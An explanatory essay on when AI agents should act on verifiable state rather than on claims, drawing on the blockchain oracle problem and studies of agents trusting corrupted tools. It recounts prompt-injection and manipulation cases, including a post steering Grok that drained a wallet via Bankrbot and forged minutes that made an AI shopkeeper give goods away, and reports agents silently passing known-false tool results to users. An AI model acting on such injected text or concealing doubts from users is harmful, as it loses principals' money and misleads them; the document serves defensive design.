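# When an AI agent should act on verifiable state instead of on what it is told

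## Background: claims, state and the oracle problem

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions with effects outside the conversation, like paying, deploying, deleting or approving. Such an action is right only if certain facts hold, and the agent often has nothing but someone's claim that they do. For example, suppose a retailer's support agent can send money. A customer writes that a staff member approved a full refund yesterday and asks for the payment, and the agent has to decide whether to send it.

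Companies already sell customer-service agents that can process refunds. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced new capabilities for its agents, including refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Testers have also begun to include customers' claims about promised refunds in their tests. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent for a short status update on a support ticket. The ticket contains a planted comment in which the customer says an employee promised a full refund and a discount.

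The customer's sentence is a *claim* (or testimony), a statement about the world that reaches the agent from a user, a document, a tool or another agent. A *precondition* is a fact that must be true for an action to be right. A refund has several preconditions. One is that someone with the authority approved it. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, also requires its refund agent to verify the customer's identity, look up the order and confirm eligibility before moving any money. *Verifiable state* is a fact that the agent, or a program acting for it, can read or recompute without relying on the party making the claim. An approval in the finance department's system is verifiable state as long as customers cannot write to that system.

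Where text is stored does not determine whether it is a claim or state. The ticket in the benchmark belongs to the company, and the agent reads it through the company's tools, but the customer wrote the comment on it. Reading the comment establishes only that the customer wrote it. An agent that copied the comment into its update as fact would add the customer's unverified claim to the company's records.

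The difference between a claim and the recorded state can matter even when the claimant is honest. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposed actions against records the agent has already read. In a simulated example from the paper, a customer returning a $989.70 tablet asked for the refund on a Mastercard, and the agent agreed. The order record showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, and the retailer's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. The system therefore rejected the Mastercard refund.

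An agent that reads state still has to trust someone. The clerk who entered the approval may have made a mistake or may be related to the customer. But the agent now relies on a party the designer chose instead of the party that wants the money. Blockchain engineers have worked on this shift in trust for more than a decade, with programs that pay out automatically but cannot look up outside information.

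### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers, called nodes, copy and keep synchronized without a central authority. It relies on two cryptographic tools that are also useful outside blockchains. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains both.

A *hash* is a short digest that a fixed procedure computes from data of nearly any size. The same data always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a digest. Someone who keeps a document's digest can therefore later check whether the document has changed.

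A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It proves which key signed the message and that the message has not been altered since, but not that the message is true. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, gives the example of academic records that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signs and puts on a blockchain. A forger can upload a fake certificate but cannot sign it with the university's key. If the university signed a false certificate, the signature would still be valid. Readers accept the certificate because they trust the university, and the signature only shows that it came from there.

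Nodes gather signed transactions into blocks, and each block carries the hash of the block before it. Altering an old transaction changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. To hide the change, a forger would have to rebuild every later block and get the other nodes to adopt the rebuilt chain. Yaga and colleagues prefer "tamper resistant" to the more common "immutable", because an attacker with enough resources can replace recent blocks.

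Strangers may run the nodes, and some may cheat. A *Byzantine fault* is a failure of any kind by a participant, including lying and telling different parties different things. Assuming Byzantine faults is much harsher than assuming crashes, since a crashed machine only goes silent. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (Hu and Ruan, 2026) adds that attackers in the classical theory disregard cost, whereas attackers on blockchains usually want a profit.

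A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. All the nodes that execute it must derive the same result, because the result becomes part of the shared ledger. This is how the network does without a referee: a node need not take anyone's word for a balance if it can rerun the transactions and arrive at the same figure. If one node runs the code and gets 3 while another gets 7, agreement breaks down, as the ethereum.org page *Oracles* explains. (Ethereum is a widely used blockchain that supports smart contracts.)

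Blockchains restrict contracts, however sophisticated, to data that is already on the chain or that a transaction passes in, because other nodes must be able to recompute the results. Suppose a contract could fetch the current exchange rate between Ethereum's currency and the dollar from a website. Two nodes running the contract a few seconds apart could get different rates, and a node that joined years later and replayed the history might find that the website had closed. Honest nodes could then disagree about who was owed what.

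### The oracle problem

Many useful contracts still depend on outside facts, such as prices, election results or the arrival of a shipment. An *oracle* is a service that reports such facts to a smart contract. *Oracles* describes the usual arrangement, in which a contract on the chain receives requests for data, and a program outside the chain queries a source and writes the answer to the chain in a transaction. Every node then reads the same stored value, even if the source later changes. Beniiche (2020), in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles*, stresses that the oracle is the layer that queries and relays data, and is distinct from the source, which may be a website, a sensor or a person. A false value can therefore enter the chain either because the source is wrong or because the oracle alters a correct reading.

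Once the value is stored, the nodes agree that the oracle reported nine degrees, but they have no way to agree on whether it was nine degrees outside. This gap is called the *oracle problem*. A contract executes correctly on whatever value it receives, even if that value is false.

Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023), in *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, illustrate the problem with two developers who write a contract that transfers cryptocurrency between them according to the temperature in a given city on a given date. One developer bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day. The nodes work correctly, all computing the same result from the same stored value, and the money goes to the developer who paid the bribe. In another version, the contract pays out every day for a year based on that one reading. Even if the other developer discovers the fraud at once,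 the payments continue, because nobody can correct the stored temperature and the contract has no term for stopping them.

The analytics firm Chainalysis, cited by Duley and colleagues, counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost decentralised finance (lending and trading services built from smart contracts) $403.2 million. Oracle manipulation covers more than bribing reporters. In the largest case Duley and colleagues describe, from 2020, someone caused the damage by briefly pushing up the actual price of a currency.

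Engineers have tried to solve the oracle problem in several ways. Some oracles attach a cryptographic proof that the data came from a particular server and arrived unaltered. Others collect reports from several parties, or require reporters to put down a deposit that they lose if their answer is out of line. These methods make a false report harder or more expensive. Caldarelli argues that none of them solves the problem, because it is primarily epistemological rather than technical. A cryptographic proof shows that the data is unaltered but not that it was true when it was sent, and a group of reporters can collude.

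That argument seems right, but it is easy to overgeneralize. Caldarelli also holds that the severity of the problem depends on how heavily an application relies on data it cannot verify, and that particular solutions can be reliable enough for particular uses. With the signed diploma, for example, an employer can use the signature to confirm that the university issued the certificate, but learns almost nothing from it about whether the graduate can do the work. So it is usually more useful to ask whether a specific source can be trusted for a specific fact than whether oracles in general can be trusted.

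### What carries over to AI agents

Yaga and colleagues note that faulty sensors and false entries by people trouble digital systems generally, with or without a blockchain. Hu and Ruan call the weak spot a "cross-domain boundary", meaning any point where a system imports an external claim and changes its own state under a different set of trust assumptions. The refund agent sits on such a boundary because it pays out the company's money in response to a customer's message. If the approval never happened, reasoning soundly from the message doesn't make the payment correct, just as correct execution didn't help in the thermometer example.

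A more capable model therefore does not solve the problem by itself. It may reason better about the customer's message, but it still has nothing else to check the message against. Caldarelli reaches the same conclusion about proposals to use AI inside oracles to spot anomalies, extract facts from documents or score the reputation of sources. These uses improve filtering, but the model still depends on the integrity of its inputs, just as an oracle does.

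An agent has one large advantage over a contract because it can check records itself. Thousands of nodes do not have to reproduce its work, so in principle it can open the order record or search the list of approvals. Where the company keeps such a list, paying on the customer's word is a design choice, and usually a poor one. The agent shares the contract's limitation only for facts that no accessible record holds, such as whether the parcel arrived broken.

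The agent compares poorly with the contract in what it accepts as input. A contract typically takes a value of a predetermined type, such as a number or a yes or no, from a source its programmer fixed in advance. The sample oracle contract in *Oracles* hard-codes the addresses of three reporters and counts answers only from them. A language model takes free text, which in a support channel can come from anyone. That text can also act as instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

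The bribed oracle could misreport the temperature, but it could not change the 10°C threshold. A message to a language model can do more harm because it can misstate the facts and also change the rule the model applies, by asserting that the approval exists and that the policy no longer requires one.

The AI company Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a small shop for its staff. *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that, during a vote on a name for the shopkeeper's supervisor, which was another AI agent, an employee told the shopkeeper that an entire part of the organisation had voted for one option. The employee offered no evidence, but the shopkeeper accepted the claim. The *Wall Street Journal* later ran the same kind of shop in its newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account, reprinted by To Vima, a reporter there produced forged board minutes that suspended both the supervisor's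 authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the minutes, accepted them and made everything free, whereas a smart contract would have had no input through which to receive them.

Those shops used 2025 models, and their customers were trying to cause trouble. Anthropic also said that the newsroom model had fewer guardrails than its public products and may have lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew. The episodes show that agents can be misled this way, but not how often current agents are.

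Repeated pressure can also change a model's answer, whereas a contract computes the same result from the same input every time. The *Journal* reporter who forged the minutes had earlier worn the shopkeeper down in an exchange of more than 140 messages. Other models can apply the same pressure. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three language models judged how 1,189 real-world questions had turned out, all working from the same evidence. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. When the three debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

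A contract that receives a temperature of 400°C will act on it unless its programmer set a limit, but a language model can react to a nonsensical value without one. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tampered with the web search results that 14 models received and counted how often the false value reached the final answer. The average rate was 68.0% for plausible values, such as a former chancellor's name in place of the current one's, and 12.6% for unrelated values, such as "11" in place of the name. Agents often made extra tool calls when the results were corrupt, and some expressed doubt about a result in their written reasoning but still passed it on to the user.

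This sensitivity to nonsense probably catches a fair number of accidents, such as a garbled field or a result from the wrong query. It protects much less against a person who wants a refund, because that person controls the text and will make it plausible.

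## How readily AI agents act on false statements

In a September 2026 experiment on 14 models, Yang and colleagues tampered with three tools, including web search. A tool's output is also a claim, because the agent usually sees only the result and has to trust the service that produced it.

In the search tests, agents answered 418 factual questions while another language model rewrote the search results so that a chosen wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. In the sub-agent tests, agents had to summarize documents they could not open, relying on reports from a helper model that does part of a task and reports back. Each report contained one false headline claim. In the third set of tests, agents solved arithmetic problems with a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and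 reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The *adoption rate* is how often an agent used the false content in its final answer, out of the cases in which a tool delivered it. A high adoption rate does not prove poor judgment, since an agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to believe its search results. The *override rate* is therefore more telling. It is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages across the 14 models were:

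| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

False search results made the models abandon more than half of the answers they already had. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered results. A model's resistance to one tool's errors is also a poor predictor of its resistance to another's. Muse Glimmer, one of the smaller models, gave up a correct answer in only 4.7% of arithmetic cases but in 59.1% of search cases.

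Agents relied more on the tools when they knew less about the subject. They adopted 76.6% of false answers about quickly changing facts and 59.7% about facts that never change. They also adopted false claims about recent papers more than twice as often as false claims about well-known older ones. The facts that justify a refund or a deployment resemble the quickly changing ones, since no model learned in training whether a manager approved something yesterday. The 76.6% rate is therefore probably the better guide to how often agents would act on false statements about them.

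More capable models did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 of the search questions. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%), and developers have released stronger models since.

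Errors also add up when a task needs more than one tool. On 54 problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged over 98% accuracy when both tools returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% when both were corrupted.

### Noticing an error and passing it on

An agent can notice a contradiction and still give the user the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers, which two Qwen models expose in full. In the arithmetic runs where these two models gave the corrupted number, they had remarked on a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and had written down the correct value in 64% to 73%.

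Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user about the tool. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%. The pattern in the reasoning is less clear for the GPT and Gemini models, because their developers provide only summaries of it, and many of those summaries don't mention a conflict.

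The experimenters also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three of the models, recorded just after a tool result arrived. They used only cases in which the agent went on to accept the result. The classifiers separated true results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, so at least for arithmetic, the models seem to contain information about the error but fail to use it.

The channel through which a false statement arrives also matters. Six models adopted the false arithmetic result 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but 1.8% of the time when it came in the user's message. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had a tool at all, and the models adopted false search content about equally often through either channel. Still, the arithmetic finding raises the concern that an agent might trust a customer's comment more when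 it arrives through the company's own software, as in the support ticket case, than when it arrives in a chat window.

### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried several such instructions on six models. One was to look for independent counterevidence with a different follow-up query whenever a result conflicted with what the agent knew. This verification prompt reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for sub-agents and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, without reducing accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Another instruction, to compare results with prior knowledge, reduced adoption further for search and sub-agents. But it also made agents doubt correct results, and their accuracy when search returned correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

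These gains are small, but the experimenters corrupted the follow-up searches too, so an agent that did exactly as instructed found the same false answer again. The result shows that checking again through the same channel achieves little. The experiment didn't test how well the prompt would work if the agent could reach a source that nobody had tampered with.

Reliability labels did about as well as the verification prompt. When the experimenters marked altered search results as "low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for the label "high" and 75.4% with no label. Without that instruction, the labels had no clear effect. Further training cut adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and in that case accuracy with unaltered results fell by 1.7 points.

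An agent that still accepts 70% of results marked as unreliable does not treat the label as a reason to stop. A designer who knows a source is unreliable should probably not pass its output to the model as evidence.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

Agents can still benefit from their tools. The six models in the prompt tests averaged about 53% on the search questions when answering from memory and 94.2% with unaltered search results. A tool's value depends on how much it helps when it works and how much it hurts when it misleads. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Don't Blindly Trust It*.

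The researchers kept the agent, its prompt and its available actions the same, and varied only whether the tool returned proper evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. The main task was answering questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 with proper evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence, which consisted of paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions.

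Misleading evidence can be worse than none because an agent keeps working from the wrong pages, whereas with no pages it falls back on what it knows. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps in the misleading condition, so part of its collapse may come from fruitless searching rather than from believing a false answer. The effect also depends on how long the misleading results continue. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later ones worked normally, its score recovered to 39.1.

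These scores give a rough estimate of how often a tool must mislead an agent before the agent does better without it. Suppose the tool misleads on a fraction *q* of questions and works on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's expected score with the tool is then 44.8(1 − *q*) + 4.7*q*, which is higher than its score without the tool, 22.3, as long as *q* is below about 56%. For GPT-4o, which answers more questions correctly without the tool, the break-even point is about 21%. A decent search engine should mislead much less often than either figure, so an agent is usually right to trust it.

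However, the estimate assumes that errors are random and all cost the same. Neither assumption holds for the refund agent. A dishonest customer causes an error where it is profitable, and one wrong payment can cost more than many correct ones save.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries returned consistent answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all of the heavily corrupted results, but scores improved only a little because the agent then had only its own memory to rely on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made things worse. An agent deciding on a payment has a better fallback than one answering a quiz, because it can hold the payment and ask someone. The models date from 2024, and the ordering of the three conditions is more likely to carry over to current agents than the exact scores.

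Both experiments used planted errors, so neither measures how often tools go wrong in normal use. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that tools made on their own. Its agent answered questions about images using tools that read text, detect objects or estimate depth. Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% did the reverse, and the rest had no immediate effect. In the 309 cases where the tool was wrong and the agent had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer 43 times (13.9%).

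That is far below the override rates in the planted-error tests. Liu and colleagues treat the figure as a rough estimate because two automated rounds of labelling disagreed on about a third of the cases. The agent could also look at the image itself, whereas an agent that is told of an approval cannot check the claim unless someone gives it access to the approval records.

### Two mistaken transfers

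AI agents have already lost money by acting on false statements. In one of the best-known cases, on 22 February 2026, a stranger on X asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 and received tokens nominally worth about $441,000, though the case is less about gullibility than it first appears.

The agent's creator, Nik Pash of OpenAI, had given it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. The man who wrote to it claimed that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed money for treatment. The agent had no evidence for the story and may not have believed it, since it regularly sent a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to people who begged, along with a mocking comment. If the transfer had gone as planned,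 it would have cost about $300.

The rest of the loss had a different cause, which Pash explained in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the pen name pashpashpash. The agent's previous session had crashed, erasing its only record that it owned the 5%. In the new session, it read old transcripts and relearned its habit of giving to beggars, but not what it owned. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, saw a balance of 52 million, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent the entire balance.

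ForkLog reported that an X user suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the units wrong by a factor of a thousand. This seems less likely, because the intended amount would then have to be exactly a thousandth of everything in the wallet.

According to Pash, the agent did check verifiable state, and it read the balance correctly. But a total balance doesn't show how many tokens a purchase has just added. The agent also needed the balance from before the purchase. Checking a source that no claimant controls is of little use if the reading doesn't measure what the action depends on.

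The size of the loss is also uncertain. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, but the recipient sold them for only about $40,000 because such a large sale drove the price down.

In the second case, someone set out to take the money. Grok is xAI's chatbot and posts publicly on X, and Bankrbot is a separate bot that can trade and transfer cryptocurrency. An X user got Grok to post text that Bankrbot treated as an order to pay, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* dates the event to 4 May 2026, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

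Bankrbot correctly identified who had written the post, but it treated authorship as authority to spend. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Grok writes posts in response to strangers, so a stranger who could steer its wording could also spend from the wallet.

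About 80% of the money was recovered. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on people coordinating after the transfer, not on any limit in place beforehand.

### Claims made to an AI shopkeeper

In the first phase of Anthropic's shop experiments with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Most of these customers did not need to lie, since asking was often enough. After an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

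In the second phase, with newer models, some employees did make claims. One was an unsupported report of a vote on the supervisor's name. According to Anthropic, this led the shopkeeper to announce that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the experiment had to take back control. Another employee reported seeing people take items without paying. The report may have been true, but the shopkeeper did not check. It asked what was missing so that it could message the unknown thieves, and began negotiating an hourly wage for the employee to act as its security officer. It backed off when a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

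A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told the newsroom's AI shopkeeper that charging for items broke a company rule, which the reporter had made up, and demanded that it stop. The shopkeeper set every price to zero, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Someone at the newspaper could have confirmed whether the rule existed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks.

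Andon Labs has since opened a store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna agreed to give a customer a free sweatshirt for promising to make a YouTube video about the store. No record could have confirmed that promise at the time, but Luna could have withheld the sweatshirt until the video appeared.

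Since these stories don't give a failure rate, the more useful evidence concerns what Anthropic changed between the two phases.

One change added the supervisor, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that the supervisor ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A second agent's review adds little if both agents rely on the same account and neither checks it.

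A required procedure worked better. The shopkeeper now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting a price for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and Anthropic found both more realistic.

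## Listing and sorting the facts a decision depends on

Anthropic's price-checking rule worked because someone had decided in advance which facts a quote depends on. A designer can do the same for any action by listing its preconditions and working out how the agent could find out whether each one holds.

Only actions that change something need this treatment. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a system that pauses an agent before every "write", meaning any action that changes the state of its environment. If the software's interface labels its operations as reading, creating, replacing or deleting data, a program can pick out the writes without a language model. A second agent, which may look things up but not change anything, then checks that the write's arguments match what the environment offers, that it is clear which person or object the write refers to, and that the write respects the constraints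 in the task.

Those checks give a designer the beginnings of a list. Each line should be a full sentence that could turn out to be false. "Approval" is too vague to check, whereas "Alice approved a refund of at least $120 on order 81, and her approval is still in force" can be compared with a record. The designer then asks three questions about each line:

- Who could know it?
- Who gains if the agent wrongly believes it?
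- Can the agent read it without relying on the claimant?

Asking who could know a fact weeds out sources that only repeat it. A support worker who writes "item arrived broken" in a ticket usually knows no more than the customer's message. Asking who gains is an old test of witnesses. In *Of Miracles*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives "an interest in what they affirm" as one reason to suspect them. But a false statement doesn't need a motive. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between AI agents, points out that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. If the agent can read the fact for itself, it should normally do so, and then it matters much less who else could know the fact or who gains.

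A list made this way can still omit a fact the decision depends on. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, describe an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent predict what the action will achieve, write down specific ways it could be wrong, and only then look for evidence of each. The order matters because a model that lists and checks possible errors at the same time tends to list only those that seem easy to resolve.

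On the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the same agent completed 58.4% without checks, 63.5% with *ACCORD*'s method (*ACCORD* itself reports 69.8%) and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The tasks mainly test whether an agent has understood its user and the user's data, so these results are weak evidence about resisting a liar. BlackSwan also lets the agent proceed when it can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt. That is reasonable if the doubt is whether the network will fail, but a refund agent should probably refer an unresolved doubt about a payment to a person.

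The same exercise adds a line about earlier refunds to the refund list, because a refund that Alice properly approved could still be wrong if the retailer has already paid it.

### Four classes of fact

The facts on such a list fall into four classes, which differ in the best evidence an agent can get and in what it must still take on trust.

| Class | Examples | Strongest grounding | Still taken on trust |
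|---|---|---|---|
| Readable facts | A balance, a signature, a test the agent can rerun | Reading the original record or repeating the computation just before acting | The people who keep the record, and the route from it to the agent |
| Witnessed events | An approval, a delivery scan | A record by someone other than the claimant, tied to this exact request | The witness's honesty and accuracy, and that nothing has since undone the event |
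| Movable quantities | A market price, a sensor reading | Several independent readings over a period too expensive to influence | That nobody has pushed the quantity itself |
| Judgments | Meaning, intention, quality, the future | A decision by a named person with the authority to make it | The judgment itself |

A readable fact is more or less the same thing as its record. For example, a customer's store credit is whatever the retailer's ledger shows. But a witnessed event, such as an approval, can happen without anyone recording it, and a record can describe an event that never happened. An agent that relies on an approval therefore needs a trustworthy witness as well as access to the record.

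A fact's class also depends on what the agent can do. "The tests passed" is a readable fact for an agent that can rerun the tests, and a witnessed event for one that can only consult a log. In PCM, a sender backs each claim with log records that it cannot write, and the receiver marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's report never counts as proven. Ghosh tried the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which were lies, and it fully accepted 10 of the lies. In all 10, the tests had passed, the code had changed, the tests had then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. A receiver that could rerun the tests would have caught all 10.

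An agent also can't use records from a claimant to establish that something did not happen, because the claimant chooses which records to send. To find out whether the retailer has already refunded order 81, the agent has to search the full list of payments itself.

A movable quantity can mislead even when everyone reports it honestly. A thermometer beside a heater correctly measures the air around it, and in the 2020 currency attack the price did rise briefly.

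An agent cannot settle a judgment by reading state, but it can instead confirm that an authorised person has made that judgment. This does not show whether the person decided well.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) analysed agent policies from three benchmarks and found that simple program checks could enforce many of the security and safety requirements, in most cases with little overhead. For example, one rule blocks every other tool until the user has authenticated. A program can enforce this rule perfectly without determining whether the user's complaint is true.

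### A refund of $120 on order 81

In the main example in *PCM*, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. Suppose the order was for a kettle, the customer says it arrived broken, and the return period has ended, so the customer also wants an exception to the policy.

| Precondition | Who could know it | Who gains if the agent wrongly believes it | Readable without the claimant? |
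|---|---|---|---|
| Order 81 exists, and this customer paid at least $120 for it | The retailer | Someone using an invented order or another person's | Yes, in the order system |
| The amount is within an approved limit of $200 | Alice | The customer | Yes, in the approval system |
| The kettle arrived broken | The customer | The customer | No |
| The customer deserves an exception | Nobody for certain | The customer | Only the supporting facts |

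The paying agent can read the order directly, so it should open order 81 itself and check the buyer, the amount and any earlier refunds, even if the requesting agent reports having already fetched the order. This check still relies on the retailer's database being right.

The approved limit combines a witnessed event, Alice's approval, with simple arithmetic. In Ghosh's version, the approval covers only order 81, lasts an hour and does not allow the agent to pass its authority on. The receiver checks all these terms. The designer also has to decide whether the $200 limit applies to each payment or to the total, since two $120 refunds would each be under the limit but add up to $240. The agent still has to trust Alice, who may have approved the refund only because the customer told her the kettle was broken.

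The only witness to the damage is the customer, who wants the money. A delivery scan shows that the parcel arrived but not what condition it was in, and any photograph comes from the customer. The retailer can get independent evidence by asking for the kettle back and having a warehouse worker inspect it, though the worker can usually tell only that it is broken, not when it broke. Inspecting a cheap item may also cost more than it saves, so a retailer might sensibly pay on the customer's word, provided that it does so by deliberate choice and tracks how often each customer asks.

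Whether the customer deserves an exception is a judgment. The agent can look up how many exceptions the customer has already had and what the policy allows, but these records can't settle whether the customer deserves another. Someone with the authority to make exceptions should decide. A second AI agent that has only the customer's story is a poor substitute, as the lenient AI supervisor in Anthropic's shop showed.

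What Alice meant to approve also matters. If she had looked into the damage and agreed to waive the return period, the agent can rely on her approval for both the damage and the return period, but it can't rely on it for either if she only set a spending limit.

### Deployments, prescriptions and leases

An agent deciding whether to deploy new software faces a similar mix of facts. It can rerun the tests and use a hash to confirm that a reviewer approved this exact version. Outsiders can change the current server load by sending traffic. Whether the change does what users need is a matter of judgment.

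Even an accurate record that a test command succeeded doesn't prove that any tests passed. Ghosh notes that a command can run a set of tests and then report success whatever the result. Other commands succeed after selecting no tests. The test program may also read its settings from a folder that the agent can write to. A designer should therefore fix the exact command in advance and keep the settings where the agent can't change them.

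In medicine and law, most of what a decision depends on is a matter of judgment. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's agent to renew a painkiller prescription at a higher dose. The agent can read the current prescription and confirm that a doctor reviewed it in March. But the decision depends on how bad the pain is, why the patient wants more, and whether the benefit will outweigh the risk of dependence. Or suppose a tenant wants an agent to send a notice ending a lease because the landlord broke its terms. The agent can read the dates and signatures, but deciding whether the landlord's conduct amounts to a breach requires interpretation, and how a court would rule can only be predicted. The agent should still check what it can, because a wrong date can ruin a good case. But passing those checks isn't a sufficient reason to act, and a doctor or lawyer should make the decision.

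### Checking a nearby fact

Designers often check something close to the precondition because it is easier. The most familiar example is confirming who sent a message instead of whether it is true. But the sender is the party in doubt, as Ghosh points out, and a lying agent can sign a false message with its own key. In Ghosh's benchmark, plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 lies, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh also designed the protocol that did best, and the others mostly aim to establish who sent or authorised a message. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how little a sender's identity reveals about whether a message is true than for ranking the protocols.

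The same mistake can happen with approvals. Agents choose the names of their tool calls. Under an early draft of PCM, an agent could therefore label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it, and then cite the approval as permission for a refund. A sender could also cite a real approval for $5 when asking for $50. Ghosh changed the rules so that the receiver can check whether an approval covers the request sent with it. Both crypto agents made this kind of mistake, Bankrbot by checking authorship and Lobstar Wilde by reading its total balance.

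A designer can catch many of these errors by asking whether the reading would look the same if the precondition were false. For example, a delivery scan looks the same whether the kettle is intact or broken. When the reading would look the same, the agent needs a different or additional reading.

### The case for taking people's word

An agent that believed only what it could read for itself would be hard to deceive but nearly useless, because it couldn't accept a customer's description of a fault or a colleague's remark that the Berlin office is closed today. Even Hume, whom philosophers often cite for his suspicion of testimony, thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from it.

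Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that the listener may believe the speaker unless there is a reason not to.

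Hume argued that we need reasons to believe a report because nothing about a report guarantees that the event it describes happened. He thought people trust reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts, so they should trust a kind of report less when it has matched the facts less often. Thomas Reid, another eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to believe it. On this view, testimony is as basic a source of justification as perception, so people don't have to prove that testimony is reliable before relying on it, just as they don't have to prove that their eyes are reliable before using them.

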